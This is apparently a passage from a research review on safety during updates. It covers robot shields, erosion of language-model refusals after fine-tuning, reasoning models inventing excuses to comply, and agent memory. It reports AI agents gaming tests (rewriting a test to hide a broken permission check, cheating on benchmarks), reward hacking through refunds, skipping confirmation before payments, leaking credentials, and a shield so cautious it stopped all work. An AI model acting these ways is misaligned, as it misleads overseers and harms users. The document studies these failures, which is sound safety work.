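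Measurements are noisy, so a tightened bound has a small chance of being wrong. The system deducts this chance from a safety budget, a limit on the total probability of a violation, and stops tightening the bounds when the budget runs out. A learned policy can decide when to use the budget and how to weight the measurements, but only without seeing their values. Otherwise it could pick the measurements that happened to make the brakes seem better than they are.

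Unshielded agents crashed an average of 94 to 987 times during training, depending on the setting. Shielded agents never crashed, whether the shield was fixed or adaptive, but they did their tasks better with an adaptive shield, whose bounds could tighten. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the average return was 6.6 with an adaptive shield, 4.5 with a fixed one and 6.7 with none. With a fixed shield, a robot that had to find a bridge in the dark never learned to cross it.

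The proof assumes that the equation has the right form, that the initial bounds are true, and that the statistics of the measurement noise are known. In most of the experiments, each episode was allowed a risk of one in ten million, so a million episodes could carry a total risk of up to 10%. For a robot that stays on site for months, the most important limitation is that the bounds only tighten. If $\theta$ falls because the brakes wear, the shield keeps relying on the old, higher bound. Engineers would have to include wear in the equation or reset the bounds regularly.

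Other shields adapt more freely to changing conditions but give weaker guarantees. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses a learned model to infer the current conditions. Its theory bounds the average rate of harm, it needs data from before deployment, and its tests were all in simulation. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps relearning from new data, and has to trade safety against the exploration needed to collect it.

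### A shield that stopped the robot

A shield can prevent violations simply by preventing the robot from working. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own shield did this. The shield was meant to limit the robot's speed and keep it inside its workspace and out of a forbidden zone. It was part of a system for robots whose skills keep changing, which also had a gate for approving new versions.

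The shield was tested on six tasks in robosuite, a robot simulator. Each task was run for 50 episodes with the shield and 50 without. During each episode, unsafe commands were injected to make the robot move too fast, leave the workspace or push down hard.

| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction | Actions discarded | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
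| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Stack blocks | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sort several objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Insert a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% | 0% |

The shield removed 98 to 100% of violations on the five single-arm tasks, but the robot didn't complete any task while the shield was on. The forbidden zone extended 5 cm in each direction from the centre of the workspace, and the shield added a margin of 8 cm, so the zone covered an area the arm had to pass through. Whenever the arm was inside it, the shield set the entire command to zero. That blocked movements out of the zone as well as into it, and on the single-arm tasks it also blocked the gripper.

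In an earlier version, the program also never passed the arm's position to the shield, so the shield used a default position at the centre of the forbidden zone and blocked every action. Qin and colleagues fixed this before the test in the table, but the badly placed zone alone was enough to stop the robot.

On the two-arm task, the shield checked the position of only one arm, so it missed many violations by the other. This task had the worst violation figures even though the shield discarded three-quarters of the robot's actions.

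The success figures are weaker evidence than they look. Four of the tasks used untrained policies, and the trained policy for stacking never succeeded even without the shield. Only the two-arm policy succeeded without the shield, in one episode out of 50 (2%). The picking, placing and sorting tasks also used identical simulated environments. The share of discarded actions is stronger evidence, because an arm that receives almost nothing but zeros can't do useful work, however good its policy.

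Qin and colleagues' original evaluation counted violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not completed tasks, so a shield that stopped the robot scored perfectly on the main measure. They suggest two checks that would have caught the faults: confirming that the shield allows a movement known to be good, and that the position it receives matches the one the simulator reports.

Evaluators should measure the share of episodes that are both safe and successful. In Bolla's experiments, the filter lowered one policy's success rate from 88% to 83%, but the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose by 19.5 points, because many of the successes without the filter had involved violations.

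Evaluations of safety filters should report unfinished episodes separately from failures and safe successes. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), adding a filter to a policy reduced failures from 44% to 15% of episodes. Safe successes rose only from 52% to 57%, while unfinished episodes rose from 4% to 28%, so the filter had mostly turned failures into unfinished episodes.

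### Forgetting behind a shield

Even a shield that lets the robot finish its work can hide damage to the policy. Suppose the March version of the warehouse robot's policy proposes crossing the yellow line on 2 of every 1,000 approaches, and the April version on 60. If the shield blocks every attempt, the safety record shows no crossings in either month.

Forgetting matters even with the shield in place, because a worse policy relies on the shield more often. If a dirty sensor made the shield miss one unsafe proposal in 1,000, the March version would cross the line about twice in a million approaches and the April version about 60 times.

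Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, calls this the filter-masking problem and recommends recording both the action the policy proposed and the action the system carried out. Evaluators can then compare the violations the proposals would have caused with those that remained after correction. In simulations of building heating, a simple rule-based controller's average violation score fell from 0.736 to 0.302 after correction. Wang also tested controllers with their last safety layer switched off. Without it, one neural controller drove the simulated heating to physically absurd settings, and its energy use rose from about 590 kWh to 2.6 million kWh. This test is practical in a simulator but too dangerous to run on a robot near people.

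Wang compares different controllers rather than successive versions of one policy, but an operator can use the same kind of records to detect forgetting. For each intervention, the operator would log the policy version, the state, the proposed action, the executed action and the rule that triggered the change. If the intervention rate jumped after an update, for example from 2 to 60 per 1,000 approaches, that would be a warning even if the robot never crossed the line.

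The rate can also rise because the robot is visiting the line more often or because engineers have tightened the shield's limits. The operator can check whether forgetting is the cause by feeding the same logged states to both versions of the policy, without moving the robot, and comparing the actions they propose. A low rate doesn't prove the robot is safe. The shield can't count dangers it doesn't detect, such as the second arm's violations in Qin and colleagues' test, and the rate doesn't cover situations the robot hasn't encountered since the update.

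According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, one advantage of shielding is that the agent can concentrate on its task without having to learn how to avoid danger. Such an agent may therefore have little safe behaviour to forget when it adapts, and may depend on its shield from the start.

Developers can train the policy to need fewer safety interventions. Wang penalises reliance on the safety layers during training, which reduced total corrections for one small controller from 0.329 to 0.261. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train with the same filter they will use in deployment and learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), Phan, Grosu and colleagues retrain the learned controller after it proposes an unsafe action and then return control to it, whereas in the traditional design the baseline controller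 keeps control.

This kind of training makes the intervention rate harder to interpret, because a policy can lower the rate by avoiding what triggers the shield instead of avoiding the danger. On the two-arm robot, a penalty for interventions would have trained the policy to avoid unsafe movements only in the arm that the shield was checking.

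## Updating a language model's weights without losing its refusals

Engineers can build a shield for the pedestrian zone because they can specify its coordinates, but nobody can define "harmful requests" that precisely. Although developers can filter a language model's inputs and outputs, much of the protection is only a learned tendency to refuse, which an update can weaken.

### How developers train and measure refusal

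A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has had no specific training in when to refuse. Developers then fine-tune it on instructions paired with good answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. Many also use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with two released chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which already refused most harmful requests. They gave some copies extra refusal training on 256 examples and others on about 10,000. For the larger set, they took toxic requests from a public dataset and had GPT-4o write the refusals.

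Fine-tuning of this kind minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a request, $y_i$ is the desired answer and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that answer. A refusal with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training makes the refusals more probable. A company that later adapts the model to its own work uses the same formula with different examples. If those examples include no harmful requests, nothing in $L$ rewards the model for refusing, just as nothing in the warehouse robot's reward mentioned the yellow line.

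Testers measure refusal by sending the model a fixed set of harmful requests and having a second model judge the answers. The harmful-answer rate is the share of answers judged unsafe. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when the requests aren't disguised. Rates from different papers aren't directly comparable because judges and thresholds differ.

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a running Python program.

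### What a hundred harmless examples can do

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. Guo and colleagues measured how little data this takes by fine-tuning each model on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They went through the examples five times in batches of 20, updating the weights only 25 times.

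| Starting model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Knowledge test before | Knowledge test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6% | 75% | 69% | 55% |
| Llama, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 86% | 66% | 52% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 60% | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen, as released | 7% | 64% | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen, 256 extra refusals | 0% | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra refusals | 0% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

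Training on Dolly, a second set of ordinary instructions, led to harmful-answer rates between 65% and 80%. With either dataset, the copies with 256 extra refusals had a perfect score before the update but ended up worse than the released models. A refusal test before an update is evidently a poor guide to how well the refusals will survive it.

Qwen lost 3 to 5 points on the knowledge test and Llama lost 14 to 16, so Guo and colleagues' description of the loss of general ability as limited is fair only for Qwen. Llama's large drop after 25 updates suggests that the training settings were harsh, and gentler settings might preserve more refusals. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the harmful-answer rate after ordinary fine-tuning rose from 53% to 80% with increases in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change.

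### What changes inside the model

Any loss of refusals through new training is catastrophic forgetting in the sense used so far. Researchers disagree about what the network loses. The simplest account is that new training overwrites the weights that let the model recognise a harmful request. If so, the damage should grow with the amount of new data and extend to other abilities.

Guo and colleagues found damage like this when they fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The released Llama model's knowledge score fell to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. But its harmful-answer rate was 71%, slightly lower than after 100 examples, so most of its refusals had disappeared before the broader damage occurred.

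In a variant of this account, a few harmless examples may happen to push the weights in directions that undo the refusal training, in which case removing them should protect the model. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 examples that conflicted least with refusal, as ranked by two published methods. This filtering reduced the damage to the Llama copy with 256 extra refusals but didn't prevent it. The copy's harmful-answer rate was 54% with one method and 62% with the other, compared with 83% for random examples.

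Guo and colleagues' own explanation is that the model still recognises harm, but the recognition no longer leads to a refusal. They call this a failure of routing. To look for it, they calculated how strongly each layer of the network favoured words that begin a refusal over words that begin a compliant answer. If $z_w$ is the score for word $w$, the margin is

$$m = \max_{w \in \text{refusal}} z_w - \max_{w \in \text{compliance}} z_w.$$

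Suppose the best refusal word scores 12 and the best compliance word scores 8. The margin is 4, which makes the refusal word $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable. If fine-tuning raises the compliance score to 15, the margin becomes −3, and the compliance word is about 20 times as probable, although the refusal score hasn't changed. Similarly, in the real models, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers after fine-tuning, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended up higher.

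The two-weight robot from the first section fails in the same way. Its second weight is still −0.4 and still responds to the yellow line, but the first weight has grown large enough to outweigh it. So even a clear case of forgetting can leave a system able to recognize danger.

Guo and colleagues place the failure near the network's output. They used the Fisher matrix to measure how sensitive the model's answers were to small weight changes. Elastic weight consolidation takes its importance scores from the same matrix. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions.

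They also copied the original model's internal state at the last layer into the fine-tuned model, which restored 97% of the refusal margin. This result does little to locate the fault, because the last layer's state determines the next word almost directly, so copying it should restore the margin wherever the fault lies. Copying states from earlier layers restored less of the margin, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers had changed too.

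In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) identify a small set of directions in the model's internal state that are associated with refusal, and report that fine-tuning shifts the state away from them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was largest around layer 16 of 32. However, they measured only layers 8 to 24, so their figures don't cover the last layers, and much of their analysis uses deliberately harmful training data. The two papers agree that refusal depends on a few directions inside the model, but disagree about where those directions fail.

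### Reasoning toward compliance

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can lose refusals in another way. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models that developers had made by training existing models further on mathematics, science or programming. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. Developers trained one of these versions, s1.1, on only 1,000 science and puzzle problems.

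These models could still recognise harm, labelling 95 to 99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them. Their written reasoning often included a statement that a request was illegal, followed by an innocent explanation the user had never given. One such explanation was that a person asking how to steal customers' card details was testing a shop's security. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training data for the most common phrases of this kind and found none, so the model hadn't simply copied them.

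They then tested whether the excuses affected the outcome. In 102 cases, they paused the model at a sentence that contained an excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. The original sentences shifted the model's internal state toward compliance by 3.1 units on their scale and reduced its signal that the request was harmful by 2.9. The rewritten sentences had almost no effect on either. When they strengthened the harm signal after an excuse, the model refused more often.

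Excuses appeared in only about 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so the rest must have other causes. The training had also made s1.1 more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning. That fits the routing account and means the excuses may partly result from the stronger tendency to comply.

### What each explanation predicts about recovery

If fine-tuning erased the model's ability to recognise harm, developers would have to teach it again, perhaps separately for each kind of harm. If the model still recognises harm but this no longer leads it to refuse (a routing failure), the repair should be easier, because training on a few example refusals could restore the link. If reasoning is at fault, the model should be safer when it answers without reasoning, and training on examples of reasoning that ends in refusal should help.

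In Guo and colleagues' experiments, models regained lost refusals quickly. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Refusals also partly returned without new training when the experimenters made each answer begin with an apology. This lowered the harmful-answer rate from 86% to 35% in the Llama copy with 256 extra refusals, and from 60% to 2% in the copy with 10,000.

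This supports the routing account, but the apology result has a simpler explanation. A model that has begun with an apology will probably go on to decline, whether or not it has recognised any harm. The 10 examples might also have taught the model to decline too often. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with quiz-style tests, and scores mostly held steady, although one repaired model lost 11 points on yes-or-no reading questions. These tests wouldn't show whether the model had started to decline harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

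The prediction about reasoning also has support. Yong and Bach cite earlier work that found reasoning models became much safer when forced to answer without reasoning. They also added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to s1.1's original 1,000 problems and repeated the training from the start. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse, but it refused anyway. The examples seem to have worked mainly by making the model less inclined to comply, so even here the balance between complying and refusing may matter more than the excuses.

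### Models that train on their own tasks

In all these experiments, people chose the training data and could have added refusals to it. Adding refusals is harder when a model generates its own tasks. Shao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5 7B for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. They gave each model harmful requests every 10 steps, and the share of safe responses declined gradually over the run. Safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

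One of the two models in the 200-step runs was a base model, as were some of the other models in the before-and-after comparisons. A base model has no trained refusals to lose. Its safe responses may reflect patterns in its original training text, or it may have answered too poorly to be harmful. Self-training that made it better at following instructions could then lower its safety score without removing any restraint. These runs are therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a released chat model.

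The starting model may also explain why recovery was limited. A short round of safety training raised one self-trained base model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Under the routing account, a few examples can repair a connection that earlier training built, but a base model may never have had that connection.

Two other tests started from models that had already had further training. An agent built on the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also became less safe after training in environments and on planning tasks it had generated.

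The other was SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses its own training tasks, practising harder ones based on its recent failures. Before self-training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, which imitate trusted web pages to steal passwords. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites. Its rate of unsafe intentions, as judged by GPT-4o, rose in most risk categories tested.

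In the phishing failure, the user's request was harmless. The danger was in the environment, as it is for a robot on a wet floor, so a test made up only of harmful requests would have missed it. A developer who lets such an agent practise needs to keep some dangerous pages in its tests, even if the agent rarely encounters them in training.

Even temporary updates carry some risk. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that brief training on a user's own prompt can weaken refusals in some smaller models, while larger ones barely changed.

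### Choosing safety examples to mix in

Developers can also protect refusals with replay, by mixing examples of refusals into the new training data. Pham and colleagues studied which examples to choose. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, added different sets of safety examples, and scored the answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful).

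Researchers first compared four kinds of safety example, 50 at a time: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and answers to harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Choosing these refusals evenly across categories of harm gave the best results overall.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random choice | Harm score, refusals spread across categories |
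|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Careful selection helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference at 1,000. Helpfulness scores on ordinary instructions stayed stable. The table compares models fine-tuned with and without safety examples, so it doesn't show how much safety the original model lost. The same selection method beat random choice on models that had already been instruction-tuned. With 100 examples, it lowered the harm score of instruction-tuned Llama 3 from 0.83 to 0.70.

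Fifty refusal examples hardly helped in Pham and colleagues' mixture, yet 10 were enough to repair Guo and colleagues' models. The two studies used different models and tests, but they also introduced the refusals at different times. Pham and colleagues mixed the 50 refusals with 20,000 ordinary answers, whereas Guo and colleagues trained on refusals after the harmless data. A short round of safety training after each update might therefore need fewer examples than mixing them in, but it would leave the model unprotected until that round was finished.

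### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

Developers can also restrict the training itself. One simple way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Companies often use it because it is cheap. In Guo and colleagues' tests, LoRA protected refusals well after training on 100 examples but less well after 5,000.

Peng and colleagues protect the model's response to harmful requests more directly. They record the inputs $X$ that a layer receives when the original model correctly refuses, and then allow only weight changes $\Delta W$ for which

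$$\Delta W\, X \approx 0.$$

The layer then gives almost the same output as before on those inputs, but it can change its response to others.

In the two-weight robot, both inputs are 1 at the yellow line, so the rule allows only changes to the two weights that add up to zero. If training would raise $w_1$ by 0.1, the rule instead raises $w_1$ by 0.05 and lowers $w_2$ by 0.05. Repeating this leads to the ideal weights, 1 and −1, which elastic weight consolidation failed to reach.

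The rule works only if the layer keeps receiving the same inputs. Suppose training also changes an earlier layer, so that the yellow line registers as 0.8 instead of 1. The robot's speed at the line is now $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ m/s, so it rolls over the line. Peng and colleagues therefore add a penalty on changes to the model's activations, the signals passing between its layers. They use a second network to separate these signals into many features, pick the 100 most closely tied to refusal, and penalise any change in those on harmful prompts.

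Asif and Amiri leave all the original weights frozen and train small edits to the model's internal state. Their method, RefusalGuard, minimises

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \,\lVert P\delta \rVert^2,$$

averaged over the edits, where $\delta$ is an edit and $P$ keeps only the part that lies along the refusal directions. An edit of 3 units along those directions and 4 units across them adds $9\lambda$ to the total. The 4 units across them cost nothing, so the model can still use them to learn its new task.

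The table compares each defence with fine-tuning on the same harmless data without the defence. For RefusalGuard, the baseline is LoRA, and the ranges cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Defence | Model and test | Harmful answers without | Harmful answers with | Task score without | Task score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 100 examples (Guo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 75.4% | 2.4% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
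| LoRA, 5,000 examples (Guo and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 71.2% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 65.3% |
| Weights and activations (Peng and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B, average of three tasks | 66.0% | 9.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Weights and activations (Peng and colleagues) | Mistral 7B, average of three tasks | 64.5% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) | Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
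| RefusalGuard (Asif and Amiri) | Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |

All three methods prevented many harmful answers with little or no loss of task performance, but none was reliable enough for a developer to skip retesting after each update. LoRA protected less as the amount of data grew. With Peng and colleagues' method, the harmful-answer rate rose from 35% to 68% as they increased the learning rate, so a developer who trains more aggressively than they did can't rely on the figures in the table.

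Peng and colleagues argue that a model needs both of their constraints. In a separate comparison on Llama 3 8B, the harmful-answer rate was 17% with the weight rule alone, nearly 20% with the activation penalty alone and 11% with both. On Mistral 7B, however, the rate was lower with the weight rule alone (19%) than with both (24%), so a developer would have to test the weight rule with and without the penalty on their own model.

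RefusalGuard differs from LoRA in both its penalty and how it adapts the model, so the table can't show which of the two protects the refusals. A test of different penalty strengths suggests that the penalty provides most of the protection. Without it, the harmful-answer rate was 41% and the task score was 78.1%. At a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.1$, these were 12% and 77.2%, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ they were 7% and 74.9%. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 thus improved safety less than the first increase did and lowered the task score more.

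These defences also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have. For developers with that access, the extra computing is modest. Peng and colleagues spent about seven hours on a one-time preparation of the model, and each pass through the training data then took less than 10% longer. Unlike certified weight regions, neither method proves that a refusal will survive.

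### The cost of refusing too much

Pham and colleagues found that as they added more safety examples, the reductions in harm became smaller and over-refusal on XSTest rose. The harm score doesn't measure over-refusal. They therefore recommend a small, well-chosen set. The right number for a product depends on how much its users lose when it wrongly declines. A pharmacist asking about dangerous doses loses more than someone asking for a recipe.

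The other defences might have the same side effect. Yong and Bach's safer model was less inclined to comply in general, but their reported scores for it cover mathematics, science and harmful requests. Peng and colleagues measured task accuracy, harmful answers and general instruction-following. Asif and Amiri's task tests cover mathematics, medical exam questions and general instructions. After an update, a medical model could keep its exam score but start refusing to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is lethal.

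## Letting an agent's memory and tools grow

An agent can lose its refusals even if its weights never change, because its memory keeps adding text from past work to its prompt.

Suppose the warehouse uses a language-model agent to assign jobs to its robots. After each shift, the agent stores a full transcript or a short note, such as "Staff don't want questions about routine moves". Some systems later combine several notes into a summary. When a new job arrives, the memory software retrieves some of the stored entries, usually the most recent ones or those closest in meaning to the request, and copies them into the prompt. If $x$ is the request and $\ell$ is the number of past interactions, the agent draws its answer $y$ from

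$$y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\ r(x,\ell)).$$

Here $\pi$ is the fixed model, and $r(x,\ell)$ is the retrieved text, which changes as the memory grows. After a few months of such notes, the agent might move pallets without asking anyone.

### What an agent learns from ordinary work

Shao and colleagues tested this with a coding agent built on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters. For three rounds, the agent worked on a standard set of software-repair problems and condensed its past attempts into strategies. The researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code. It refused 54.4% of the requests, compared with 99.4% without the strategies, and produced harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

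The experiment compared strategies only with no strategies, so it doesn't show whether these particular lessons lowered the refusal rate or whether any long list of coding advice would have. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. The agent had evidently been relying too heavily on its memories, but the instruction restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

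Memory can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. A customer-service agent might notice that refunds earn high ratings, then offer them to customers who haven't asked. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, because the agent exploits a measure of success in a way that harms the people the measure was supposed to serve. The warehouse robot's shortcut through the pedestrian zone is a similar failure, but here the lesson is stored in a text file.

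Shao and colleagues studied this in two ways. In one, they wrote 40 histories of actions and feedback, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave them to seven leading models along with a new query. In more than 60% of cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action that had worked before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. In a medical case, Gemini reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the histories, none of the models behaved unsafely. Because people wrote these histories, the results don't measure how often an agent would learn such lessons from its own work.

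The other experiment let a Qwen model build its own memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, with ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. With only ten queries, each one changes the unsafe rate by ten percentage points, and the logs alone can't prove that this refund caused the collapse. Deleting the refund from its memory and repeating the queries would test this directly.

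Safety declined gradually in the self-training runs described in the previous section. But if a single memory entry can change an agent's behaviour, an operator who tests once a month could miss weeks of bad refunds. Deleting the entry should be easier than undoing a change to the agent's weights, but the company will already have paid the refunds.

### Notes that are broader than the instruction

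The refund agent learned from a rating that rewarded the wrong thing. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can also mislead an agent when the original instruction was reasonable. In the experiments, an agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The experimenters then loaded that note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as sending a large payment to an unverified account.

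Without memory, the agents took unsafe actions in fewer than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The agents also sometimes skipped safety checks they could have run without disturbing the user.

Part of the problem arises when the agent writes a note that is broader than the user's instruction. For example, "Don't ask me about this file" can become "Don't ask for confirmation". If 5% of the agent's later tasks need confirmation, an agent that follows the broader note literally will fail to ask for it on all of those tasks. A model that compared 599 notes with the original instructions rated 93% as broader.

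The rest of the problem arises when the agent uses its memory. When the experimenters loaded the original transcript instead of a note, the agent could see that the permission concerned only a small chore, but it still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases. Transcripts were safer than notes overall for both models, but for Sonnet 4.6 they were about as harmful as notes when the task was to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions. The breadth ratings didn't consistently predict how much harm the notes caused, so an operator can't rely on reading notes to find the dangerous ones.

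In another experiment, agents learned a sound repair procedure by updating outdated software tests to match correct code. After ten such repairs, an agent faced 50 cases in which the test was correct but the code contained a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82% of attempts with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The rate was 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts.

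More capable models weren't consistently safer. On a benchmark where an agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, notes from the repair sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Sonnet 4.6's rate rose by only 4 percentage points, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, went from 18% to 19%.

Much smaller models are more likely to follow an outdated memory when they can't check it against another source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests four model sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on outdated facts. When an authoritative tool gave the correct answer, only the smallest model followed the outdated memory, in 19% of cases. On tasks that the models couldn't solve without memory, all four sizes gave the outdated answer at least 92% of the time.

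### Why a rising count of violations can mislead

These experiments test the effect of adding a few memories, but an office assistant may collect thousands over several months. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ask whether such an assistant behaves less safely as its memories accumulate, even if nobody tries to manipulate it.

Plotting an agent's violations over a long run doesn't by itself show how much its memory contributed to them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had agents draft replies to 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated both for an agent with memory and for one without, though the agent with memory committed more. As the company approached collapse, emails became more frequent and their subjects more sensitive, so both agents had more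 opportunities to reveal something they shouldn't.

To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues divide each failure into three parts. The precondition is that memory contains something inappropriate for the current request. The trigger is a request that causes the software to retrieve it, and the violation is the agent's use of it in an unsafe answer. They give these examples:

- An external creditors' committee asks about a company's portfolio, and the agent gives it a transaction count from an internal message.
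- An email corrects a postcode, but the agent uses the old one from memory.
- Two emails give severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory software summarises them as a range for European staff, and the agent promises a third employee £20,000.

In the last example, each stored email was accurate, so deleting false memories wouldn't have prevented the error. The error arose because the summary made two individual payments look like a general policy.

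### Fixed probes and a growing memory

The experiment keeps the test requests, or probes, fixed and changes only the memory. After every 200 interactions, the experimenters take a snapshot of the memory and give the agent the same 40 probes. The snapshot is read-only, so one probe can't affect the answer to the next. As a control, the same model also answers each probe without any memory.

An automated judge, another language model, checks the answers. A failure counts as memory-induced if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to the retrieved text. If $U(x,\ell)$ is 1 for such a failure and 0 otherwise, the memory-induced violation rate on the set of probes $T$ is

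$$q(\ell) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} U(x,\ell).$$

Suppose 14 of the 40 answers with memory are unsafe. Three of those probes also produce an unsafe answer without memory, and one of the other failures has no source in the retrieved text. That leaves ten failures out of 40, a rate of 0.25. If the rate is higher after 2,000 interactions than after 200, the probes can't explain the increase, because they are the same both times.

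Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two invented collections of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. On the invented collections, designs that searched widely through old memories reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5 as memory grew. A design that kept only recent interactions mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Designs that often retrieved summaries also tended to have higher rates. On the Enron emails, the rates were about 0.05 to 0.15.

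The experimenters chose the probes from requests that had already led at least one design to fail in a pilot run, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary request would cause harm. Randomly chosen probes gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

The judge also overcounted failures. When people checked a sample of 855 pairs of answers, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 failures that the judge had attributed to memory, and found none that it had missed. The true rates may therefore be about half the reported ones, and an even smaller fraction for the registrar, where people confirmed only 29% of the failures.

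Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size and so can't create an upward trend. But in their own audit, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe answers written without memory and 16.5% of those written with it. If the judge makes more mistakes when it has more retrieved text to consider, its errors could account for some of the increase.

A second set of experiments does not use the judge. It uses OpenClaw and SecLaw, platforms for agents that can read files and run commands on a user's computer. The experimenters replaced passwords and other credentials with unique strings, then searched the agent's answers, files and activity logs for them. Each agent's memory contained a note on a workflow that could expose the credentials, plus up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine conversations with developers.

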